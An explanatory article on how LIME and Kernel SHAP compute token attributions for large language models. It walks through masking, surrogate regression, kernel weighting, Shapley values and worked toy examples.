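# LIME and Kernel SHAP Explanations of Large Language Models

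## What is a token attribution, and what does it require from a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it one token, or small piece of text, at a time. A token attribution explains one such output by assigning each token in the prompt a number that estimates how strongly it pushed the output up or down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the features of the input.

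LIME and Kernel SHAP, two widely used methods for computing such a vector, are older than today's language models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017. Both methods alter the input many times and measure how the prediction changes.

People want these scores partly because a model can be right for bad reasons, which its accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen test posts correctly. But for one post, LIME put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to Christianity or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

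### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has five words but eight tokens, because "Krusty" splits into " Kr" and "usty", "Krab" splits into " Kr" and "ab", and the question mark is its own token. A model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 200,000 of them for GPT-5.

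The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token was "No", with a probability of about 36%.

Software usually reports a token's log probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and negative for any other. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives the example of a model that must label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The log probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", which correspond to about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Logarithms are convenient for longer answers because the log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its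 tokens.

These probabilities are useful for attribution because they can change even when the model's answer doesn't. Suppose that deleting one word from the restaurant sentence lowered the probability of "Neutral" from 98% to 70%. The model would very probably still answer "Neutral", and someone who saw only the answer would conclude that the word had no effect.

### What the provider lets one see

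How much of this a user can observe depends on the provider. There are three cases to keep apart:

- **Full access.** The user holds the model's weights (its learned parameters) and can read its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. The user can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to tiny changes in those numbers.
- **Probabilities only.** The user sends a prompt and receives text together with the probabilities of some or all candidate tokens.
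- **Text only.** The user sends a prompt and receives text.

These levels are usually called white-box, grey-box and black-box, but writers define them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) says grey-box access can include internal activations, while *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that returns an output's probability. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, reserve "strictly black-box" for access to text alone. Ribeiro and colleagues used "black box" for a model that normally returned a class probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, also calls a variant of Kernel SHAP fully black-box although it needs the returned probabilities. So a "black-box" attribution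 method may well be unusable, at least in its original form, on a model that returns only text.

Several prominent closed models don't return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows developers to request them only with reasoning effort set to "none", which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. For Claude models reached through OpenAI's software, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability setting as ignored and the response field as always empty. Google reduced access after July 2025, when Dong announced log probabilities for up to 20 alternatives per token, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and a reply on the same forum confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models.

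Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators in the same way, to queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

Text-only access is also a problem because a system that samples its next token at random can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. An answer that changes after a deletion may therefore have changed by chance, not because of the deletion. Users used to suppress this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Anthropic's interface now rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI has developers remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. Delaunay avoided the problem by running models locally and checking that identical requests returned identical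 numbers.

### Local, model-agnostic and post-hoc

LIME and Kernel SHAP are local, model-agnostic, post-hoc explanation methods, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) define these terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A local explanation concerns one prediction, whereas a global one concerns the model's general behaviour. A model-agnostic method works the same way for any model. A post-hoc method explains a model after training without changing it, but Mumuni and Mumuni warn that the explanation may not reflect the true grounds of the prediction.

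Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, a property they call local fidelity. They point out that a feature can matter a great deal near that input and little elsewhere, or the reverse. A high score for "not" in the restaurant sentence therefore does not establish that the model responds to negation in other reviews.

Methods that use gradients or internal activity trace an output back to the input through the model's computation, so they need full access to the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a way to send altered prompts and get a number for each.

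### The common recipe

LIME and Kernel SHAP share nearly all their steps. We can use the restaurant sentence as the prompt and the label "Neutral" as the output to explain.

1. Split the prompt into units, the pieces that will each receive one score. A unit can be a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. Taking words gives 12 units here.
2. Draw masks. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per unit, in which 1 means "keep" and 0 means "remove". The mask 110111011111 removes the third and seventh words, "not" and "really".
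3. Turn each mask into a perturbed prompt by means of a removal rule. If the rule is deletion, this mask produces "I am sure if I like this restaurant a lot". Other rules insert a placeholder or rewrite the passage.
4. Send each perturbed prompt to the model.
5. Record the target score, the single number whose changes one wants to explain. With access to probabilities this could be the log probability of "Neutral". With text only, a function called a scalarizer must turn the reply into a number, for example 1 if the reply is "Neutral" and 0 if it is anything else.
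6. Fit a surrogate, a simple linear model that predicts the target score from the mask.
7. Read off one coefficient per unit.

For a prompt with m units and a mask z = (z₁, …, zₘ), the surrogate has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where φ₀ is a constant and φ₁ to φₘ are the scores. The fit chooses them so that g(z) lies as close as possible to the recorded target scores. If the coefficient on "not" came out at 0.8, then in the surrogate keeping that word would raise the log probability of "Neutral" by 0.8, which multiplies the probability by about 2.2. A negative coefficient would mean that the word counts against "Neutral".

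LIME and Kernel SHAP differ mainly at step 6, in how they weight each mask in the fit. LIME gives more weight to masks that keep most of the prompt, while Kernel SHAP uses weights that make the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A unit's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over all the orders in which the units could be added.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the same perturbed samples and presenting that estimate to the user. The coefficients alone do not show whether the fit is good.

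The attribution vector has one entry per input unit and none for the output, which enters only through the target score. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes explaining an answer token by token, which requires running the procedure once for each output token. For a six-token answer to the eight-token Krusty Krab question, this yields six vectors of eight scores. Computing a single target score for the whole answer instead yields one vector of eight scores.

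Token attribution takes many queries to the model. With 12 units there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible masks, and each extra unit doubles the count, so in practice one draws a sample, whose size is called the sampling budget. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that Shapley values take a couple of hundred queries or more.

The time a call takes depends heavily on how much text the model writes. Delaunay measured how long an explanation took with 512 perturbed inputs. It took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on models built to return probabilities over fixed options in a single step. On an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, it took about 15 seconds when the model produced only one token, and between 4 and 41 minutes when it wrote structured answers or reasoning.

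### Two toy cases and leave-one-out

With only three units, we can list every mask. The two cases below are invented. They use deletion as the removal rule, and the target score is always 0 or 1.

In the refund case, a shop's model grants a customer a refund only if the customer's message contains all three of the phrases "arrived broken", "receipt attached" and "bought last week". The target score is 1 if the model grants the refund.

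| "arrived broken" | "receipt attached" | "bought last week" | Target score |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the flag case, a model screens messages for fraud and flags any that contain at least one of the phrases "gift cards", "wire transfer" and "act now". The message in question contains all three. The target score is 1 if the model flags it.

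| "gift cards" | "wire transfer" | "act now" | Target score |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to score the phrases skips the surrogate altogether. Leave-one-out removes one unit from the full prompt and records the drop in the target score:

score of unit i = (target score of the full prompt) − (target score without unit i)

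Leave-one-out needs m + 1 calls to the model, one with the full prompt and one with each unit left out. Some researchers call this method occlusion. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it with the log probability of a generated token as a typical target score. Even m + 1 calls can be a burden when the units are passages of a very long prompt, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out values at once.

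In the refund case, the full message scores 1 and removing any one phrase lowers the score to 0, so each phrase receives 1 − 0 = 1 and the attribution vector is (1, 1, 1). In the flag case, the score stays at 1 when any one phrase is removed, so each phrase receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the vector is (0, 0, 0).

Both vectors correctly show that each phrase was necessary for the refund and that no single phrase was necessary for the flag, but they divide credit poorly. In both tables, going from no phrases to all three raises the target score by exactly 1, yet the leave-one-out scores add up to 3 in the refund case and to 0 in the flag case. These are two forms of interaction, which occurs when the effect of several units together is not the sum of their separate effects.

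Prompts with this structure are easy to construct for a real model. Delaunay instructed models to classify a routine, non-urgent clinical note as needing immediate care whenever certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", appeared in it. In 16 of the test cases, two words had to occur together, as in a two-phrase version of the refund rule. In another 28, any one of two or three words was enough. Redundancy also occurs naturally, for instance when a patient's note contains two warning signs and either would justify immediate care. Because a real model returns graded probabilities, leave-one-out tends to give redundant words a small score rather than exactly zero. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant signs lowers the probability from 0.989 to 0.943, so a sign that could have produced the classification on its own receives a score of 0.046.

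Leave-one-out gives zeros in the flag case because its masks cover only the top four rows of the table, and the target score is 1 in all four. A broken filter that flagged every message would produce the same four rows and the same vector (0, 0, 0). The two filters differ only in the last row, where all three phrases are removed, so telling them apart requires removing several units at once.

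## How does LIME compute a weight for each token?

In LIME, a word's weight is its coefficient in the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to be explained, L measures how badly g predicts f near the original prompt, π determines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks:

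L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the target score of the perturbed prompt that mask z produces, and g(z) is the surrogate's prediction of that score. The kernel π weights each squared error. An error of 0.2 adds 0.036 to the sum if the mask has weight 0.9, but only 0.0004 if it has weight 0.01.

### Words as ones and zeros

A classifier may use features that people can't interpret, such as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore give the surrogate a separate, interpretable representation of the input that contains only ones and zeros. For text, they use a bag of words, which has one entry per distinct word and ignores position, so removing a word removes every occurrence. The restaurant sentence, "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", has 12 words but only 11 entries because both occurrences of "I" share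 one.

The LIME software package can also score each position separately. According to its documentation, this option is only for classifiers that use word order. Language models use word order, so the calculations below treat the 12 words as separate units.

The representation limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, a behavior that no list of present and absent image patches could explain. A language model that responded to the order of two sentences would pose the same problem, since masking can remove words but can't reorder sentences.

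### Drawing and weighting the masks

LIME randomly chooses how many words to remove, then which ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies software in which this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to m, the number of units. With 12 words, one mask in 12 removes exactly one word. Tossing a coin for each word would produce such a mask only 12 times in 4,096. Every draw removes at least one word, so the software adds the full prompt once, as the first sample.

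Each mask then receives a weight from an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

D(z) is the distance between the mask and the original prompt, and σ is the kernel width. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The original prompt is a list of m ones. If a mask removes s of the m units, the distance works out as

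D(z) = 1 − √(1 − s/m)

The mask that removes "not" and "really" from the restaurant sentence has s = 2 and m = 12, so its distance is about 0.087. With a width of 0.25, its weight is 0.89. A mask that removes six words has weight 0.25, and one that removes eleven has weight 0.0003.

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on the number of removed words. Deleting "not" and deleting "a" therefore count as equally small changes to the restaurant sentence, although deleting "not" changes its meaning far more.

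### Choosing K words and fitting their coefficients

Ribeiro and colleagues keep explanations short by allowing at most K words a nonzero coefficient. In the formula, Ω is zero for a surrogate that respects this limit and infinite for any other. Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so they approximate it in two steps, which they call K-Lasso:

1. Select K words with Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.
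2. Fit the surrogate again on the selected words alone by weighted least squares, which minimises L without any penalty. This undoes the shrinkage that Lasso applies to the coefficients it keeps.

With K = 3, nine of the 12 restaurant words would receive no score. These words could still have an effect, but they would not be among the three selected.

The package differs from the paper here. It selects words by other methods unless the user asks for Lasso, and it fits the final model with ridge regression. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them towards zero but usually doesn't make them exactly zero.

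### The toy cases with equal weights

The refund and flag cases each have only three phrases, so we can fit the surrogate to all eight masks instead of a sample. We keep all three phrases, use no penalty and give every mask the same weight, as an extremely wide kernel would. The surrogate includes a constant, which the package fits but the 2016 formula omits.

With equal weights, each coefficient is the average change in the target score from adding that phrase, taken over every combination of the other phrases. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves this and identifies the average as the Banzhaf value from game theory. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) attributes the result for yes-or-no rules like these two to Hammer and Holzman (1992).

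In the refund case, the two phrases other than "arrived broken" can be present or absent in four combinations. Adding "arrived broken" changes the decision in only one of these, when both others are present, so its coefficient is 1/4. In the flag case, adding "gift cards" changes the decision only when both other phrases are absent, so its coefficient is also 1/4. By symmetry, all three phrases in each case have a coefficient of 1/4.

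The constant equals the average target score minus half the sum of the coefficients:

- Refund: 1/8 − 3/8 = −1/4
- Flag: 7/8 − 3/8 = 1/2

For the full message, the surrogate therefore predicts −1/4 + 3/4 = 0.5 in the refund case and 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 in the flag case. The true target score is 1 in both. In each case the surrogate accounts for only 43% of the variation in the target score across the eight masks.

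LIME gives the same attribution vector, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), for a rule that requires all three phrases and a rule that requires any one of them. The results differ only in the constant term, which displays of word scores usually omit. The scores add up to 0.75, although going from no phrases to all three raises the target score by 1. More generally, Sarpong and Commey state that LIME's kernel does not satisfy the axioms that define Shapley values, one of which requires the scores to add up to that total change.

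### How the kernel width changes the question

Now let the kernel favour masks close to the full message. With a width of 0.25, the full message has weight 1, a message with one phrase removed has weight 0.58, and one with two removed has weight 0.06. The empty message has a weight of about one ten-millionth. Refitting the surrogate to the same eight masks at several widths gives these results:

| Kernel width σ | Refund: score per phrase | Refund: prediction for full message | Flag: score per phrase | Flag: prediction for full message |
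|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The last row matches the leave-one-out scores in both cases because a very narrow kernel gives significant weight to only four masks: the full message and the three messages with one phrase missing. The surrogate has four adjustable numbers, a constant and three coefficients, so it can fit the target scores for those masks exactly. Each coefficient then equals the drop in score caused by removing its phrase.

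*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes LIME in general as approaching Banzhaf values when the kernel is very wide and leave-one-out values when it is very narrow. It supports the leave-one-out limit with an argument and experiments, but without a formal proof.

With a wide kernel, LIME therefore estimates a phrase's average effect across heavily cut versions of the message, while with a narrow kernel it estimates the effect of removing that phrase alone. Both estimates are reasonable, but in the refund case they differ by a factor of four. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out all approximate the model with a linear function but use different neighbourhoods. They also prove that when a model is not linear, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other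 neighbourhood badly, so which explanation is best depends on the neighbourhood chosen.

The choice of width can even reverse a coefficient's sign. In one document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. These widths are for a kernel that divides by 2σ² instead of σ². *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a similar test on German credit records, a slight change in width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

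LIME can also give an important feature a coefficient of zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed a version of LIME for tables of numbers and tested it on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on two features. At a width of 1, their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero, while the first was not.

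Narrowing the kernel can also fail to produce leave-one-out scores, because a penalty can outweigh the data. Suppose we fit the refund case by ridge regression, adding the sum of the squared coefficients to L. At a width of 0.1, the three messages with one phrase missing have a combined weight of only about 0.1, so predicting them correctly reduces L very little. Each phrase's score then falls from 1.00 to 0.03, and the refund vector is close to the flag vector.

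Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found the same effect on image classifiers in *GLIME*. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's surrogate was nearly constant and explained almost none of the variation in the model's output, even with 2,048 samples. Their analysis measures distance by the number of removed image regions, which makes the weights shrink much faster than cosine distance does on text.

A separate weakness is that LIME does not require the surrogate to agree with the model on the full message it explains, so the toy surrogates could predict 0.5 and 1.25 where the true value was 1. More samples don't help, because the toy fits already used every possible mask. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with two methods that require this agreement. On four benchmarks, those methods made smaller errors with 100 samples than LIME made with 100,000.

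### What the coefficients estimate on text

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME's coefficients settle to on text as the number of perturbed texts grows. They left out the step that selects K words. For a wide kernel and a long text, the result is simple. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write it as

coefficient of word j ≈ 3 × (Aⱼ − Ā)

where Aⱼ is the average target score over the perturbed texts that keep word j, and Ā is the mean of these averages over all words in the text. The coefficient is therefore a comparison with the other words. It is positive if texts that keep word j score higher than texts that keep a typical word.

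We can check the formula on a model that outputs 1 if the word "urgent" is present and 0 otherwise. Texts that keep "urgent" have an average score of 1. Texts that keep some other word also contain "urgent" about two-thirds of the time, so their average score is about 2/3. The formula gives 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 for "urgent" and 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0 for every other word, as expected.

Mardaoui and Garreau also studied a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In the wide-kernel limit, their results imply weights of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. They ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using the software's own kernel width, and the weights agreed with the theory's predictions for that width. The words in the rule received large weights, and all other words received weights near zero.

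The same theory shows that the way LIME draws masks affects the toy cases. Every drawn mask removes at least one unit. If the refund message contains only its three phrases, no drawn mask produces a refund, and the target score is 1 only for the one full copy that the package adds. With a wide kernel and many samples, the refund scores therefore approach 0, while the flag scores approach 1/2. Neither matches the 1/4 from equal weights, because LIME does not draw all eight masks with equal probability. This distortion matters most when someone splits a short prompt into a few large units, and it fades in longer prompts. If the three phrases are among 20 units, the theory gives about 0.30 per phrase for both the refund and flag scores.

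LIME's coefficients are linear in the target score, so if one score is the sum of two others, each of its coefficients is the sum of the corresponding two. Because log probabilities add up across tokens, the six per-token attribution vectors for the Krusty Krab answer sum exactly to the vector for the whole answer, provided that every fit uses the same masks and no step selects K units.

The models in this theory are much simpler than a language model. Mardaoui and Garreau's linear models, for example, score a document by its TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. For these models, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, on tables of numbers, LIME correctly ignores features that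 a linear function does not use. It can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees.

Lopardo and colleagues came closer to language models by analysing a classifier with one layer of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. They found that LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly proportional to the word's contribution to the output minus the contribution of the placeholder that replaces it. A word can therefore score near zero because the placeholder contributes about as much. The approximation closely matched LIME's actual output, but a large language model has many layers, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors in such approximations could accumulate from one layer to the next.

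### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the words that a classifier uses. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words for any one review. These models can be read directly, so the researchers knew which words each one used. LIME listed up to 10 words per review and recovered more than 90% of the words used, on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often changed nothing, as in the flag case.

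The measure was recall, the share of the correct words that appeared in the explanation. It did not penalise extra words or test whether the weights had the right size or sign. LIME used 15,000 perturbed texts per explanation, which takes little compute with a small classifier but a lot with a language model.

Ribeiro and colleagues then compared the newsgroup classifier with a second one, trained on the same posts with many of the misleading words removed. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of 819 web pages for each class (57.3% against 69.0%).

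The researchers asked crowd workers without machine-learning expertise which classifier would do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each way of producing and choosing the explanations, and each worker saw six-word explanations for six posts. Most identified the better classifier, and more did so with LIME than with the one-word-at-a-time procedure. In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which averaged 3.6 minutes each, it was considerably more accurate on the web pages.

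Both studies show that LIME can draw a person's attention to an obviously irrelevant word. The ranking needs to be only roughly right to do this. The newsgroup data also suited the method unusually well, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, and asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. They then showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions.

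| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same people answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without an explanation. Nearly half had suspected snow before they saw any explanation.

These experiments used small text classifiers, such as decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, and an image-recognition network for the photographs, rather than modern language models. Each model returned a number directly, so nobody had to decide how to score a written answer.

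More recent work adapts the weighted fit to language models. Rezaee and colleagues use sentences as units, about 15 to 24 per prompt, and a kernel width of 0.25. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses a smaller open model to compute how likely a closed model's output is under each perturbed prompt. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the coefficients then describe the smaller model's response to the prompt, which may differ from the closed model's.

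## How does Kernel SHAP compute a score for each token?

Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's weighting kernel with one that has no width to choose. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived this kernel so that the surrogate's coefficients equal Shapley values, which give SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) its name.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in game theory in 1951, as a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the units of the prompt. For any set S of units, let v(S) be the target score of the perturbed prompt that keeps the units in S and removes the rest. Now start from the empty prompt, add the units one at a time in a random order, and record how much the target score changes when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of unit i is the average of this change over all possible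 orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain unit i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of units in S, m is the number of units in the prompt, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the m units in which the units in S, and no others, come before unit i. The second bracket is the change in the target score when unit i is added to S.

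The refund message has three phrases, which can be added in six orders. In each order, the target score stays at 0 until the last phrase is added and then jumps to 1, so the last phrase gets all the credit. Each phrase comes last in two of the six orders, so its score is 2/6 = 1/3. In the flag case, the first phrase added raises the target score to 1 and the others don't change it. Each phrase comes first in two of the six orders, so its score is also 1/3.

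The three phrases are interchangeable in both of these cases, but not in a third invented case, the mixed case. Suppose the shop grants a refund if the message contains "receipt attached" and at least one of "arrived broken" and "wrong colour", and the customer's message contains all three. "Receipt attached" triggers the refund whenever it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so its score is 2/3. "Arrived broken" triggers it only when it comes second, right after "receipt attached", which happens in one order, so its score is 1/6. "Wrong colour" also scores 1/6, by the same reasoning.

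### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify the use of Shapley values by three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** For the full prompt, the surrogate's prediction equals the model's target score. The constant and the scores add up to exactly that number.
- **Missingness.** A unit that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero. When the units are pieces of the prompt itself, all of them are present and the property holds automatically.
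- **Consistency.** Suppose the model changes so that adding a unit raises the target score by at least as much as before, whatever other units are present. That unit's score must not fall.

Their theorem states that only one linear surrogate of this kind has all three properties, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values. Leave-one-out and equally weighted LIME both satisfy consistency, because each averages a unit's effects with fixed, nonnegative weights. But both fail local accuracy, as the toy cases showed.

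The theorem needs a fourth condition, symmetry, which requires that two units with the same effect in every combination get the same score. Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 proof by Young that included this condition, but they argued that it was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample with the same structure as the refund case. If each of the three phrases is scored by the change it causes when they are added in one fixed order, the scores are (0, 0, 1), which satisfy all three original properties. Only the Shapley values satisfy all four. The mistake doesn't affect Kernel SHAP's scores, because the Shapley formula already treats interchangeable units alike.

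A more serious limit is that the theorem holds for a given mapping from masks to inputs, so the removal rule and the target score must both be fixed first. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for the software library that grew out of the 2017 paper, shows how much the removal rule matters. A sentiment classifier gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 for "positive", where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement. If the classifier's mask token replaces each of the words "like" and "this", the log-odds drop to 0.60. If a single ellipsis replaces both words, they drop only to 4.22. Removing the same two words therefore lowers the log-odds by 4.56 or 0.94, depending on what replaces them.

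The tutorial also scores the tokens of one film review twice, using a different target score each time. When the target is the probability of "positive", "Worth" has the largest absolute score, at 0.164. When the target is the log-odds, "but" does, at −1.739. Each combination of removal rule and target score has its own unique vector of Shapley values, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which combination to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any one version.

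### From an average to a regression

The formula requires the target score for every possible set of units, and it looks nothing like a regression. Lundberg and Lee explain the link informally. A Shapley value is a difference between two weighted averages of the target score, one over prompts that contain the unit and one over prompts that don't. An average is also the number that fits a set of values best in the least-squares sense. So it is natural to look for weights that make a least-squares fit return exactly the Shapley values. They proved that this kernel does so, without any penalty on the coefficients:

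π(z) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, |z|) × |z| × (m − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of units that the mask keeps, and C(m, |z|) is the number of different masks that keep that many. A prompt with four units gives these weights:

| Units kept | Number of masks | Weight of each mask | Combined weight |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
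| 4 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The weights are infinite for the empty and the full prompt because the denominator contains |z| and m − |z|, one of which is then zero. An infinite weight means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on that prompt. This imposes two constraints:

- φ₀ = target score of the empty prompt
- φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = (target score of the full prompt) − (target score of the empty prompt)

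To avoid computing with infinite weights, the software sets the constant from the first constraint, uses the second to express one score in terms of the others, and fits the remaining scores by ordinary weighted regression.

Among the remaining masks, those that keep very few or nearly all of the units have the most weight, because there are fewer masks of those sizes to share it. In a random order of four units, a given unit is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or fourth, so each position contributes a quarter of the weight in its Shapley value. If the unit comes first, only the empty set can precede it, and if it comes last, only the set of all three others can, so each of those comparisons has a weight of 1/4. If it comes second, any one of the three other units may precede it, so the quarter is split among three comparisons with a weight of 1/12 each.

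The imbalance grows with the length of the prompt. For the 12 words of the restaurant sentence, a mask that keeps or removes one word has a weight of 0.083, and a mask that keeps six has a weight of 0.0003. The 24 masks that keep or remove one word are 0.6% of the total but hold 36% of the finite weight. LIME's kernel also gives more weight to masks that remove one word, but it gives almost none to masks that keep only one. Kernel SHAP gives both kinds the same weight, so its scores depend heavily on a language model's output for one-word prompts such as "restaurant" or "if".

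The mixed case is small enough to solve by hand. Let a be the score of "receipt attached" and b the score of each of the other two phrases, which must be equal by symmetry. The empty message gets no refund, so the constant is 0. The full message gets one, so a + 2b = 1. With three units, the six remaining masks all have the same weight of 1/3, and we only need to minimise the sum of their squared errors:

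| Phrases kept | Masks | Target score | Surrogate's prediction | Squared error per mask |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| "receipt attached" only | 1 | 0 | a | a² |
| One of the other two only | 2 | 0 | b | b² |
| "receipt attached" and one other | 2 | 1 | a + b | b² |
| Both others, no receipt | 1 | 0 | 2b | 4b² |

The error in the third row is 1 − a − b, which equals b because a + 2b = 1. The total is a² + 8b². Substituting b = (1 − a)/2 turns this into a² + 2(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 2/3. Then b = 1/6, so the regression gives the same scores as the count over six orders.

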